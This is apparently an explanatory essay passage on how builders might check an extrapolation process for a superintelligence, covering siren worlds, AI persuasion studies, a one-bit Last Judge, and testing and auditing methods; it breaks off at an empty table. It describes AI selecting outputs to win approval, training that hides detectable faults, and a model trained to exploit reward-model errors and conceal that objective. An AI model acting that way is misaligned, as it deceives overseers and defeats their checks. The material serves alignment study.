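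### Futures chosen to please

In 2014 the researcher Stuart Armstrong described how an output could be terrible and still please everyone who inspected it. He imagines an evil superintelligence that can only design future worlds and show them to people, who decide whether to bring one about. It has to present each world honestly, so it can do harm only through its choice of which world to present. The inspectors' questions, measures and tricks for finding out what is going on are together far simpler than a universe, so the AI can design a world that passes every check they would make and fill the rest of it with suffering. Armstrong calls such a world a "siren world".

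He thinks such a world might win him over. At first it would look complicated, wrong and frightening, but with a hint of something more. As he explored it, he would seem to learn what he had always valued, until he had no doubts left. This is uncomfortably close to Yudkowsky's account of the future he had invented for himself.

Siren worlds are possible even if no evil AI designs them, so a search through all possible futures for the one that people would most approve of might find one. Armstrong considers the objection that really good worlds should be more common, because they don't need a vast apparatus for hiding things. He replies that the search would still favour what he calls "marketing worlds", which may hide no suffering but in which everything is devoted to impressing the inspector. Suppose one superintelligence looks after independent, happy people while another controls puppets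 that can appear to feel anything. If an inspector ranks the two worlds on a scale that both superintelligences know, the puppet world will probably rank higher, because the happy people do things other than look happy.

Armstrong proposes searching less hard. One option is to choose at random among the worlds that people find acceptable, since siren and marketing worlds score very highly but are rare. Another is to compare only the futures that result from, say, 25 important yes-or-no decisions. He thinks these 2²⁵ futures, about 33 million, are too few to be likely to include a marketing world, as long as none of the decisions involves switching on an AI that itself seeks approval.

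This danger arises when approval helps to select the output, so people's approval is a useful test only if the output was not selected for it. A process with a sign error has no particular tendency to please anyone, and would reach a siren world only by extraordinary luck. But builders who keep revising the process until people like its output would be selecting for approval themselves. A bug could also do this, by replacing what people would want after reflection with what they would approve of if they saw it. Builders who hold the recognition view may be tempted to make this substitution, because they believe the right answer is the one people will approve of.

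Present-day AI gives some idea of how easily a machine can persuade people. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. Participants exchanged text messages with either an AI or a human persuader. The human persuaders included ordinary people, winners of an online persuasion tournament, world championship debaters and professional canvassers.

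In the first two experiments, the AI moved people's attitudes 13.9 percentage points further than a control conversation did. The elite debaters moved them 6.0 points less than the AI, even though the debaters had chosen their issues, researched them in advance, practised for hours and could earn £1,000 bonuses. After coaching that included practice against the AI, debaters were still 4.1 points behind. In the third experiment, the canvassers moved attitudes 5.9 points less than the AI. In the fourth, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, they gave an average of 21 pence more after talking to the AI and about 7 pence more after talking to a canvasser.

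The AI's advantage apparently came from how much information it supplied. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human speed and length, it made about 12 and did no better than the coached debaters. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and people seemed largely unable to tell accurate claims from false ones. The share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (r = 0.05) with whether the listener thought the persuader had lied or made things up.

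These were conversations with strangers that typically lasted about a quarter of an hour, and the stakes were far lower than the future of humanity. The AI was also trying to persuade, which an extrapolation process need not do. But people would still need a medium-distance output explained to them before they could judge it. If a fluent explanation can persuade them whether or not it is true, they will approve of correct and flawed outputs about equally often, and their approval will be weak evidence that an output is correct.

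Persuasion wears off. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants from the first three experiments again, five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, the researchers detected no effect on a new decision about whether to donate. People's opinion of an output several months after hearing it explained would therefore be better evidence than their opinion on the day, if the builders could wait that long.

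Caution is also warranted because people may keep choosing something they do not much like. *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans* (Gausen, 2025) presents research by the UK's AI Security Institute with nearly 100,000 participants. Over time, people sought more companionship from AI while enjoying it less. Gausen also criticises training methods that optimise for people's short-term preferences. An extrapolation process that learned from such preferences could wrongly treat people's cravings as what they wish for.

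### Moral intuitions as judges

Even if nobody tried to win them over, people would be judging the output by moral intuitions that may not deserve much trust. Suppose you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, then discover that someone gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. The belief could still be true, but you no longer have a good reason to hold it. Dale and Saad use this case to explain evolutionary debunking arguments, in which natural selection plays the role of the pill. According to these arguments, selection favoured our values because they helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, and would have done so whether or not the values were correct.

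Local debunking arguments challenge particular values, such as the desire for retribution or the preference for one's own species, while global ones, like Sharon Street's, challenge all our values at once. If the local arguments are sound, an output that abolished punishment or gave animals much more consideration might horrify people because of how humans evolved, even if the process had no bug. Dale and Saad add that debunking arguments could change which extrapolations of people's preferences are coherent. People who knew more would presumably know where their values came from, and might give some of them up. A correct process could then drop the intuitions that people today would use to judge it.

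Some philosophers reply that the argument would discredit too much. Evolution also shaped our other beliefs and our powers of reasoning, so if an evolutionary origin were enough to discredit a belief, the debunker's own reasoning might be discredited too. Dale and Saad think it may be reasonable to reject an argument that undermines so much of what we believe, though this helps more against global arguments than against local ones. Other philosophers look for a third factor that connects evolution with moral truth. David Enoch suggests that survival is at least somewhat good. Creatures that evolved to value survival would then be roughly right about it, even though selection did not favour them for being right.

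Street responded with constructivism, the view that moral facts are whatever a certain procedure would construct from our attitudes. CEV similarly starts from people's evolved values and asks what they would want, so it doesn't need their intuitions to match an independent moral truth. But Dale and Saad give a case in which present intuitions can still mislead. Someone believes that wasting food is always wrong, but reflection under full information, including certain facts about evolution, would eliminate this belief. By constructivism's standard, the person is mistaken now and would wrongly object to a world that wasted food.

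People can also correct their values. For example, someone who learns where a prejudice came from may stop trusting it. People could therefore become better judges of the output, but they would again need education before looking at it.

How much we can still trust people's intuitions depends on how wrong those intuitions are. Dale and Saad distinguish arguments that our values are disastrously mistaken from milder arguments that they are reliable but only approximate. The milder kind seems more plausible, and people with approximately correct values would certainly reject a solar system full of paperclips. They would be much less reliable at noticing TheOtherDave's subtle bugs, which might produce a world that looks decent. They might also reject a better world because of an argument they had never considered. Dale and Saad call it foolhardy to rest a high-stakes decision on how an ordinary,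 untrained adult would respond to a debunking argument.

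## Letting a Last Judge look before launch

Builders who distrust ordinary people's reactions could appoint a Last Judge instead. Yudkowsky wants the judge to be tolerant and broad-minded, because one who refused as soon as something shocked them would stop even a good future.

### One person and one bit

The judge would come in at the very end of the project. After the programmers finish the extrapolation process, the AI uses it to predict how the future would turn out, but doesn't act yet. The judge looks at the prediction and returns one bit. If it is a 1, the AI starts for good and the programmers have no further control over it. If it is a 0, the AI shuts down. Yudkowsky compares this to letting the people in charge have an off switch but not a steering wheel, since the judge can stop the AI but can't ask for changes.

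Arbital adds that after a 0, the programmers should learn nothing more, including what the judge saw or why the judge refused. For example, the volunteer might sit in a room with explosives that go off if the answer is 0. This would stop the judge from revealing more, but a judge who expects to die for refusing has a strong reason to approve. The builders would need a volunteer who would rather die than allow a bad future. After a 1, secrecy hardly matters, because the programmers can no longer change anything.

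It is less clear what the judge would look at. Yudkowsky expects the process to predict broad features of the outcome and a range of possibilities, not every detail. Even so, nobody could inspect a whole future civilisation, so something has to select the parts that the judge sees. If the AI selects them, and its flaw is that it has missed something people value, it may be unable to identify which parts would upset the judge. Even if it answered every question truthfully, the judge might never ask the one that would reveal the flaw. Looking could also be dangerous because, according to Arbital, the simulated future might contain things that hack the mind of anyone who sees them.

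Yudkowsky imagines a judge reviewing an AI that turns babies into permanent infants. The judge sees the weeping parents, reads wise-sounding philosophical arguments for leaving the babies alone, and has to decide whether to shut the AI down. Yudkowsky didn't expect this outcome, but he admitted he would not get ten such questions right. The parents' grief could be a sign of a bug, or like the grief of people in 1800 at some change we now approve of.

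Yudkowsky never settled whether CEV needs a Last Judge. He expected to learn what checking was necessary once the theory of Friendly AI was more complete, and he warned that a judge would be hard to set up safely. But when a reader worried that a majority might coerce a minority under CEV, he replied that the process could in theory do arbitrarily awful things, and that the Last Judge, or whatever other check the theory required, would have to approve first.

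### The two Greek teams

Moral hazard is the reason for the strict limit on what the judge can say. In *Moral hazards in AGI development* (2016), Yudkowsky uses this term for the temptation to direct a powerful AI in ways that everyone else would consider bad, such as declaring oneself God-Emperor. People who give in to it may sincerely believe that they are correcting a mistake.

Arbital imagines that the ancient Greeks invented superintelligence. If they had written their own values into it, they would have told it to bring about glorious deaths in battle. Instead, they build a CEV. One team looks at the result before launch and is horrified to find no glorious deaths in battle in the future. They will be tempted to override the result, but then they would have gained nothing by building a CEV. Another team refuses to look, to avoid this temptation. But their process has an unforeseen fault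 that appears only when a superintelligence runs it, and the AI turns their world into paperclips.

Neither team could have known beforehand that the second team needed to look and the first would have been better off not looking. The first team's horror would feel to them exactly like discovering a bug.

Yudkowsky applies the same suspicion to himself. He asks what advice he would give al-Qaeda programmers who were building a superintelligence and honestly wanted not to ruin the future, and says he follows that advice too. If the theory required them to have a judge, he would tell them to add a lot of safeguards. He wouldn't want them to find out that everybody ends up an atheist. He would rather they kept expecting Islam to triumph, so they would have no reason to meddle.

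Limiting the judge to a single bit is a compromise between the two Greek teams' approaches. The judge looks at the outcome, so an obvious disaster like the paperclips should not get through, but nobody can use what the judge saw to put battle back into the future. The judge needs limits too because, as Yudkowsky points out, overseers also face moral hazard. A judge who could give reasons could offer to approve the design in exchange for certain changes.

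A Last Judge does little to help the first team if the judge shares their values. An ancient Greek judge might reject any future without glorious deaths in battle, and the programmers would then shut down an AI that was working correctly. If they built another AI and brought it to a similar judge, they might eventually get a future that included those deaths.

### Why the number of tries matters

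Yudkowsky measures this kind of influence in bits. Choosing among n equally likely options takes log₂ n bits, so three tries give about 1.6 bits of influence over the future and sixteen give 4. In the Greek case, suppose that one design in sixteen happens to lead to a future full of glorious deaths in battle. A judge with only an off switch can steer toward such a future by refusing everything else, and will get it 18% of the time if the programmers have three tries and 64% of the time if they have sixteen.

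Yudkowsky would allow at least three tries. If CEV failed, the programmers might instead extrapolate an idealised generic human, perhaps with a push towards altruism, or an imaginary civilisation of unusually nice people. He calls it gerrymandering to search through many adequate solutions for one that suits you especially well, though he would accept some of this if humanity would otherwise perish. He also thinks programmers whose first design fails should rethink their whole strategy before trying again.

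If the first version found no agreement among people's extrapolated wishes, he would let the process search for a version that did. It could, for example, vary how far it extrapolates or try a second order of evaluation. The search would have to be small, look only for agreement, and accept an adequate answer instead of seeking the best one. A judge would then check that the answer made sense. Each variation is also an extra try, although the judge might see only the last one.

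Repeated tries are risky even if the judge has no wish to steer. Suppose that 10% of the builders' designs are correct, and that the judge passes 80% of correct designs and 5% of flawed ones. This is a much more discerning judge than the ordinary people whose horror told the builders almost nothing. On any one try, there is a 0.1 × 0.8 = 8% chance that the builders launch a correct design, a 0.9 × 0.05 = 4.5% chance that they launch a flawed one, and an 87.5% chance that the judge refuses. If they bring a new design after each refusal, the chance that they launch a flawed one within n tries is

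0.045 × (1 + 0.875 + … + 0.875ⁿ⁻¹) = 0.36 × (1 − 0.875ⁿ).

| Tries allowed | Launch a correct design | Launch a flawed design | Launch nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 4.5% | 87.5% |
| 3 | 21% | 12% | 67% |
| 16 | 56% | 32% | 12% |

In this example, a design that passes has a 64% chance of being correct, whether it was the first one tried or the sixteenth. Trying more designs is dangerous only because it makes a launch more likely. Yudkowsky assumes that launching nothing leaves humanity no worse off than before. If so, builders who would not accept a 36% risk of a flawed AI should not launch even the first design that passes.

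The example treats every design as an independent draw, but the same people, with the same blind spots, would probably make all of them. Suppose instead that one team in five is competent and half of its designs are correct, while the other four teams never produce a correct design. Overall, 10% of first designs are still correct, and one that passes has the same 64% chance of being correct. But a design that passes on the third try, after two refusals, has only a 41% chance, and one that passes on the sixteenth has about a 0.1% chance. Fifteen refusals are strong evidence that the team is incompetent, so the sixteenth design is almost certainly flawed and the judge has missed it. This supports Arbital's warning about the hidden flaws of a version that passes only after a dozen tries.

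What the builders do after a refusal also matters. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, a post on the Alignment Forum, compares two ways of using an imperfect test. In its example, 10% of training methods produce an aligned AI (one with the intended goals), and the test gives the right answer 90% of the time. If the builders discard every AI that fails and start again with another method, the one that finally passes has a 50% chance of being aligned. If they instead train the AI to pass the test, and passing is easy to fake, the chance probably stays at about 10%, because training mostly makes detectable faults undetectable.

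The post illustrates this with Alice and Bob, who each want to give a million pounds to a French speaker. Alice asks strangers to translate a sentence into French until one can, and she probably finds a real French speaker. Bob advertises the sentence and the prize on a poster round the corner. The first person to walk past looks up the translation and takes the money.

If the judge explained each refusal, the programmers could end up in Bob's position, removing whatever had upset the judge and leaving the underlying error alone. The one-bit rule makes this harder, so it protects the value of the judge's approval as well as limiting moral hazard. But it also stops the programmers from learning anything useful about the bug. If the second Greek team had used a judge, they would have escaped the paperclips without learning that paperclips were the problem.

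### Judges who know more

An ordinary judge may be too ignorant to tell a bug from moral progress. One remedy is to extrapolate the judge too, using a model of what some person or group would think if they knew more. No living person would then need to see the output.

In 2010, Yudkowsky said he looked favourably on giving such a veto to the donors of his employer, the Singularity Institute. The AI would extrapolate the donors together, weighting each by the percentage of income they had given or by some other measure of effort. Their only power would be a single veto. Weighting by percentage of income would have favoured a poor donor who gave a tenth of their income over a millionaire who gave a hundredth, but it would also have given people a reason to earn less. Yudkowsky added that he would have to amend the main process so that it didn't aim for results that would only just escape the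 veto.

Arbital describes a more elaborate version of this check, meant for Yudkowsky's case of a selfish majority that would let people create conscious beings and hurt them, even when correctly extrapolated.

1. The AI extrapolates everyone on Earth.
2. It separately extrapolates the people who contributed to the project, weighted by their contribution, and they vote yes or no on the first result. If they vote yes, the AI acts on it.
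3. If they vote no, the AI extrapolates everyone again, but leaves out any part of the extrapolation that would ignore other people's wishes and welfare if it had unchecked power. The contributors vote on this fallback.
4. If they vote no again, the AI shuts down safely and people think again.

The modeled people could undermine the check. If they foresaw the vote, they might change their wishes to get past it, so the AI deletes any such concern from the models. Contributors might also reject a tolerable result because they hoped they would like the fallback better, so the AI removes that consideration too and asks them only whether the result is too horrible to allow.

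Someone whose extrapolated self would have seized power might object to being left out of the fallback. Arbital answers that if acting unilaterally is acceptable, the builders may unilaterally leave that person out. The contributors' own influence is small because there are only three possible endings. By Yudkowsky's measure, that amounts to about 1.6 bits, the same as three tries.

This arrangement reduces moral hazard, because the real contributors never see a future they might want to adjust. It is less useful for finding bugs. Arbital assumes a case where the extrapolation works and the result is still terrible. If the extrapolation doesn't work, the AI presumably models the contributors with the same faulty procedure. A sign error that gives muddled wishes extra weight would also affect the modeled contributors, and might lead them to approve the flawed result.

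### Cederborg's objections

In *The proposal to add a "Last Judge" to an AI*, Cederborg argues that builders should not rely on an extrapolated person with an off switch. The simplest reason is that the switch might fail when needed. If the builders launched only because they trusted it, the idea of having a judge would have directly caused the disaster. Reckless people might also remove the switch because their goal for the AI seemed obviously right to them and nobody had found a fault in it.

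Sensible people might disable the judge too. Cederborg imagines a careful team whose extrapolated judge keeps refusing, while a rival team is about to launch an AI with a goal everyone knows is terrible. The careful team reasonably concludes that the judge is probably malfunctioning and launches without it. In the earlier example, a working judge refuses ten independent designs in a row about 26% of the time, so ten refusals are only about four times as likely from a judge that always refuses as from a working one. A team that already suspected a malfunction would have some grounds for ignoring the judge, but could still be wrong.

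The builders might also extrapolate the wrong thing. In Cederborg's main example, they try to protect a man called Steve by extrapolating him and giving the result a veto over the launch. But they have a mistaken, unexamined idea of what sort of thing a human mind is, so their procedure starts from something that depends on the details of Steve's neurons but is importantly different from Steve. The extrapolated being is intelligent enough to understand the whole situation, including the mistakes that led the builders to choose a bad goal for the AI. But it also knows that it didn't start out as a human, which makes it so uncomfortable about interfering with a human project that it lets the launch go ahead. The AI might then use enormous resources to hurt Steve.

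The AI would not warn anyone either. It would understand what had happened, but its goal is whatever the builders' definitions actually specify, so it would have no reason to see the result as a problem. The builders also couldn't treat the judge's approval of a procedure based on mistakes as suspicious. Cederborg thinks that any extrapolation procedure that people design as they are now will rest on some misunderstanding, so even a good judge would have to tolerate a few.

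Builders might try to avoid a shared bug by extrapolating the judge and humanity with different procedures. Cederborg replies that both procedures could still rest on the same unexamined assumption, and that requiring the judge to approve of its own extrapolation could make this worse by excluding judges who saw the problem. There is no objectively correct distance to extrapolate the judge, and going further would not necessarily help. A mistaken assumption may do more damage over a longer extrapolation, and a judge who understood the problem might have changed so much that the original person could no longer understand the judge.

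Cederborg says Steve would not stop the launch even if he also had a veto, because he doesn't understand what is wrong with the goal. That is plausible if Steve sees only a description of the goal. But Yudkowsky's proposed Last Judge looks at the predicted outcome, and Steve would surely stop the launch if he saw an AI torturing him. Cederborg's example is therefore a stronger objection to an extrapolated judge than to an ordinary person who looks at the right part of the future.

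The builders could use both judges. Suppose each judge passes 80% of correct designs and 5% of flawed ones, and their mistakes are independent. If 10% of designs are correct, a design that both judges pass has a 97% chance of being correct, compared with 64% for one judge. The Alignment Forum post suggests that a few independent, fairly good detectors could be as useful as one very good one. But if half of the flawed designs that pass the first judge also pass the second, the 97% chance falls to 74%. Shared mistakes would cancel much of the benefit of a second judge, so Cederborg's point about common assumptions still matters.

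Even a judge who works well may be bad for some people. Cederborg considers Bill, an ordinary member of the public with no special connection to the judge. The judge might save Bill from a malfunctioning AI, but might also stop one malfunctioning design after another until the builders launched an AI that did exactly what they intended, which might be much worse for Bill than extinction. Cederborg compares this to brakes that prevent a car crash and so let the driver reach a place where something worse happens. He thinks adding a judge might well be good for Bill if the AI's goal gives Bill real influence over which wishes about him the AI adopts, but finds it hard to see how it could be good for him otherwise.

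A judge can still help if its builders stay careful. Cederborg compares it to a seatbelt, which is useful to a sane driver but extremely dangerous to one who believes it makes crashes harmless. Suppose careful builders would produce a correct design half the time. With the figures above, a design that passes their judge has a 94% chance of being correct. If relying on the judge makes the builders careless, they lose some of this benefit, and they lose all of it if the share of correct designs falls to about 6%.

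## Tests that work without knowing the right answer

Software testers often have to check a program without knowing the correct output, so they look for outputs that must be wrong whatever the correct one is. Builders who couldn't rely on the public's reactions or a Last Judge might try the same methods on an extrapolation process. Nobody seems to have worked out how to apply them to CEV, so most of the applications below are illustrations.

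### The test oracle problem

To test a program, you run it and compare its output with the correct output. Testers call the source of the correct output a "test oracle". For a payroll program, the oracle could be an employee's contract. Elaine Weyuker's *On Testing Non-testable Programs* (1982) is about programs that have no oracle, or whose correct output would be impractically hard to work out. People write some of these programs to find an answer they don't already have. An extrapolation process is a program of this kind.

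*The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, uses "ground truth" to mean an imagined oracle that always gives the right answer. A real oracle is sound if every behaviour it accepts is right, and complete if it accepts every behaviour that is right. In general, no real oracle is both.

Fred's two boxes make a complete test, meaning that every correct process passes it by giving him box B. A process that fails must therefore be flawed. The test isn't sound, though, because a process that gets Fred right and misunderstands everybody else also passes.

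Testers often rely on general knowledge, such as that a crash is nearly always a fault, but Barr and colleagues note that a crash is sometimes acceptable. Likewise, a failure to answer might be the right result for CEV, since Yudkowsky allows that humanity may not want anything coherent. A tester who counted every failure to answer as a bug would reject some correct processes.

### Cases with known answers

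The simplest tests use cases where nobody doubts what the person wants. For example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky calls someone's actual decision "ground zero", the point from which extrapolation starts, so with extrapolation switched off, the process should return box A. When the builders add the single fact that the diamond is in box B, it should return box B.

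Builders could collect thousands of such cases from ordinary life. They might look for decisions that people regretted for an obvious reason, such as boarding the wrong train after misreading a timetable, and give the process only what the person knew beforehand. The potted plant would soon fail, because if its leaves picked between two boxes at random, it would get twenty cases in a row right only about once in a million attempts.

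Some of the cases should involve people with unusual preferences, because otherwise a process could pass by returning what most people want, without modelling the individual. For example, one case might involve a man who dislikes diamonds and wants an empty box for his hats.

These are all short-distance cases, and Weyuker warns that errors tend to occur in complicated cases, where nobody knows the answer. Adding harder moral questions whose answers seem obvious to the builders could mislead them, because those answers may be wrong. Yudkowsky expects that if he wrote down ten inalienable rights, he would get at least three wrong. A correct process tested against that list would then score at most seven out of ten, and builders who revised the process until it scored ten would add his mistakes to it.

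### Relations between outputs

You can test a program without knowing the right output if you know how two of its outputs should be related. For example, you may not know the value of e to the power 0.3, but you know that eᵃ × e⁻ᵃ = 1 for any a. So you can run a program that computes eˣ on 0.3 and on −0.3 and multiply the results. If the product isn't 1, the program has a bug. Barr and colleagues call this metamorphic testing. It also works outside arithmetic. A search for "cat or dog" should return at least as many pages as a search for "cat" alone.

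A program that computed 2ˣ by mistake or always returned 1 would pass the first test, because many wrong functions satisfy the same relation as the right one.

The most obvious relations for an extrapolation process are that irrelevant changes should make no difference. Renaming Fred in the data shouldn't change what the process predicts he wants, and neither should switching whether it processes him before or after Steve. The order in which Fred hears arguments is a harder case, because it may affect what he ends up wanting. A correct process could then give different answers for different orders, but it should report a large spread. If it confidently predicts that Fred will support a proposal when he hears the case for it first, and just as confidently that he will oppose it when he hears the case against it first, its confidence in at least one of those answers is hard to justify.

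The same test applies to the random numbers the program uses. Yudkowsky jokes that you could end up as ruler of Australia depending on the AI's random seed. He accepts that small things can have large effects on the future. A process could still pass if its answer varied with the seed, as long as it reported that the answer was unpredictable.

Builders could also check the process's stated confidence by running the process on random samples of the population. Yudkowsky imagines an approximate extrapolation that assigns a 99% probability to between 78% and 82% of people agreeing with some proposition. If the true figure is 80%, random samples of 10,000 people should nearly all give results between 79% and 81%. Results ranging from 60% to 95% would show that something was wrong. The fault would not necessarily be in the process, because people in a small sample might influence one another differently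 from people in the whole population. Barr and colleagues describe similar statistical checks for programs whose output varies from run to run.

The best relations for CEV may come from Yudkowsky's own definition of coherence. For example, muddled opposition to a wish counts for less. A tester could make one simulated person's opposition to a proposal more muddled and leave everything else the same. Support for the proposal should not become less coherent. A process with the sign error that gives muddled wishes extra weight would fail this test, and the tester would not need to know whether the proposal was any good.

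Some tests must require the output to change. A process that ignored its input and always recommended kindness would pass every test that changes something irrelevant and checks that the output stays the same. It would fail a test that reverses one of Fred's deepest convictions in the data and checks whether his extrapolated wishes change.

People usually have to find these relations themselves, and they can make mistakes. Barr and colleagues cite a study in which people reviewed rules that a tool had inferred from the behavior of Java programs. The reviewers misclassified half of the wrong rules. Builders who accept a wrong rule about CEV might reject a correct process because it breaks that rule.

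### Archimedes and the people of the past

One relation from the debate about CEV is that extrapolating from Archimedes of Syracuse and from a twenty-first-century American should give similar results. According to cousin_it's post, this was one justification for the proposal. A user called Lightwave argued in the comments that Archimedes would very likely reach the same answer as a modern person if he could live for a thousand years among other people, think a billion times faster and learn everything the AI knows.

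Another user, Vaniver, found the comparison silly. If Archimedes, a brain-damaged murderer and a chimpanzee all produce similar outputs, the inputs don't seem to have made much difference. The process might be replacing each individual with the same person. The user Nisan replied that chimpanzees would have a different CEV from humans, because they have a different sort of mind.

This exchange suggests a better test than the original comparison. The process should produce similar results for Archimedes and the American, and a different result for the chimpanzee. If all three results match, the process is probably overwriting the minds it is supposed to extrapolate. If the results for Archimedes and the American differ, the test is harder to interpret, because Leibo and colleagues may be right that reasonable people need not converge. Builders would also need more information about Archimedes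 than a few treatises provide, so they could use living people from very different cultures instead.

In a backtest, the builders would give the process only what they know about people in 1800, have it predict how those people's values would develop, and compare the prediction with the values of people in 2000. cousin_it's question about whether moral change is progress or drift applies here, because a process could predict two centuries of drift perfectly without finding out what anyone in 1800 would have wanted on reflection. One commenter replied that people use many of the same methods for moral questions as for factual ones, and that those methods have clearly improved. This is a reason to expect some progress, but it doesn't identify which changes were progress. The comparison with Archimedes avoids the problem, since he and the American could reach the same values on reflection even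 if neither century's values were better than the other's.

Qiu, Zhang and colleagues built a version of the backtest with language models in *ProgressGym* (2024). They collected 38 gigabytes of text dating from 1221 to 2022, nearly all of it in English. They then retrained two sizes of Llama 3 on the texts from each of the nine centuries, producing 18 models to stand in for the people of the time. They measured each model's values on 19 scales, using 5,104 questions about moral dilemmas, values and worldviews.

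An AI then went through the centuries in order and learned from the stand-ins' preferences. In one challenge it had to keep up with the current century's values, and in another it had to match the values of later centuries. In a third, the AI's outputs also helped retrain the stand-ins, to imitate how AI and its users may influence each other. Some of the methods Qiu and colleagues tried fitted the AI to the latest preferences, while others first projected the preferences one or two centuries ahead.

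The results on matching later values depended on how Qiu and colleagues trained the AI. With direct preference optimisation, a method that made no forecast got the best score, 31.7. The best scores for projecting one and two centuries ahead were 31.3 and 30.1. With reinforcement learning from human feedback, the more common technique at the time, projecting two centuries ahead scored 29.5 and the best method without a forecast scored 23.3. Qiu and colleagues call the results exploratory and found that their stand-ins reflected historical trends in values only weakly. The researchers also made no assumption about which changes were progress, so an AI could score well by predicting a century's new prejudices as well as its reforms.

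Another problem with the stand-ins is that a model of the fourteenth century may already contain the answers, because Llama 3 was trained on a great deal of modern text before it was retrained on medieval books. Göttlich, Loibner and colleagues avoided this with Ranke-4B, a family of models they announced in 2025. Each was trained from scratch on texts written before a fixed cutoff date, the earliest cutoff being 1913. Such models would allow a fairer backtest, though over little more than a century.

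Backtests are most useful for catching a process that predicts badly. If its predictions are less accurate than assuming that nobody's values ever change, builders have little reason to trust what it predicts for the next thousand years.

### Predicting how people change their minds

Builders could also test the process's predictions about living people. The extrapolation may cover fifty years, which nobody can check in advance, but an ordinary experiment can test its first year of learning and thinking. The builders would record what participants think, have the process predict how each of them will change, and seal the predictions until the participants have finished learning.

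Yudkowsky relies on a test like this once, when he considers the possibility that people make moral judgements using some hidden power of carbon atoms that no computer can match. He expects that the attempt to build CEV would then fail "early, visibly, and harmlessly", because the process would detect that it couldn't predict those judgements. This is reassuring if the process can't predict any of the judgements, but less so if it predicts most of them correctly and gets a few important ones wrong.

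Suitable experiments to predict already exist. In 2019, James Fishkin and his colleagues brought 523 American voters together for a long weekend to discuss divisive policies with one another and with experts, and surveyed them before and after. A control group of 844 people answered the same questions without attending. A process could try to predict each participant's final answers from their first ones, and the control group would show how much people's answers changed without the discussions.

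Language models can already simulate individuals to some extent. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Park, Zou and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each and gave each transcript to a language model, which answered survey questions as that person. The simulations matched about 69% of the people's answers to the General Social Survey. When the people retook the survey two weeks later, they matched about 81% of their own earlier answers, so the simulations were about 85% as accurate as the people were at reproducing their own answers.

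A later test, *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025), was less encouraging. It compared people with simulations of them across 19 studies and 164 outcomes. The correlation between a person's answers and their simulation's averaged only about 0.2, and the simulations varied less than the people did. Detailed information about each person helped to predict how people would differ from one another, but did little to improve predictions of a particular person's exact answers. Newer models may do better, but a CEV process could also make the people it extrapolates a little too similar, and so create some of the agreement it finds.

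Both studies mostly tested what people say now, which is easier to predict than how they would change. Since most people keep most of their opinions over a weekend, a process could look accurate by predicting no change. The builders should score it on how well it predicts the changes.

Even a perfect predictor of change might not be a correct extrapolation process. Yudkowsky says that CEV may leave out some of the ways people influence one another, such as searching for the most appealing trash-talk TV show, so a correct process could reach different conclusions from those real people go on to reach. Builders could get round this by testing the predictive part with the idealising part switched off. But he warns that parts you trust individually may not be trustworthy together.

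### Separate teams and shared mistakes

Weyuker describes using a second program, written by other people to the same specification, as another substitute for an oracle. If the two programs give different outputs, at least one is wrong. If they agree, that is evidence that both are right, but its strength depends on how often separate teams make the same mistakes.

John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Students at two universities, working separately from the same specification, wrote 27 versions of a program for deciding whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Knight and Leveson ran every version on a million test cases. The programs were good, and six never failed. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 of the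 cases, far more than would have happened if their failures had been independent. On two cases, eight versions failed together. Some parts of a problem are harder than others, and different programmers tend to make mistakes in the same places.

Teams building extrapolation processes would probably have read the same essays about CEV and trained their models on much the same text, so they could make the same mistakes. Suppose that each of two teams has an independent 10% chance of producing a correct process, and that two flawed processes have a 0.1% chance of agreeing. If the teams' outputs agree, there is a 93% chance that both are correct. But if in 5% of cases both teams make the same mistake and produce the same wrong output, that chance falls to about 16%.

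Disagreement would also be harder to interpret than in the missile experiment. If the teams had the same exact specification, a difference in their answers would reveal a bug. But if each team had to decide what "knew more" means, their answers might differ and both be acceptable. The teams could find out whether a bug or their different interpretations caused the disagreement by exchanging specifications and building each other's version. This would take a lot of work but be quite informative.

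### Planting flaws on purpose

These tests would be more useful if the builders knew how many flaws the tests miss. In the 1970s, Harlan Mills suggested a way to estimate this for ordinary software. Someone secretly adds 50 bugs to a program, and the testers look for bugs without knowing which ones are artificial. Suppose they find 40 of the 50, along with 12 real bugs. If real bugs are as easy to find as artificial ones, the testers have found about 80% of the real ones too, so the program had about 15 real bugs and about three remain.

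Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) did something similar with AI in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a language model to exploit errors in the reward models that score answers during training. It learned to give the answers it believed the reward models would rate highly, even when users wouldn't want them. They also trained it not to reveal this objective. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. The three teams with access to the model's internals and training data found the hidden objective. The fourth, which could only talk to the model, did not.

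Bricken, Wang and colleagues at Anthropic later gave the same task to AI investigators in *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025). A single investigator found the hidden objective 13% of the time. Combining the findings of many investigators raised the success rate to 42%. *AuditBench* (2026), by Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, extends the method to 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour. How easily an AI investigator could find a behaviour depended heavily on how it had been planted. Models that had learned it from documents were easier to investigate than models that had learned it from demonstrations.

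Builders of CEV could put a hundred deliberate errors into copies of their process, count how many the tests caught, and still not know how many natural errors the tests would catch. That makes it hard to estimate how many errors remain. The builders would also be planting only the kinds of error they had thought of. A low catch rate would be easier to interpret, because tests that miss obvious planted errors can't be very good.

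The results also suggest that testers should examine how a process reaches its output. A team with only the final list of humanity's wishes would be in much the same position as the team that could only talk to the model.

### Three flawed processes

Consider three invented processes, each with one error.

The muddle process models every individual correctly, but has the familiar sign error when it combines their wishes.

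When the average process has no record of a person's view on something, it fills the gap with the average person's view.

In the fading process, each simulated person loses 1% of their remaining concern for strangers every simulated year. After fifty years, about 61% is left (0.99⁵⁰).

| Test | Catches the muddle process? | Catches the average process? | Catches the fading process? |
|---|---|---|---|
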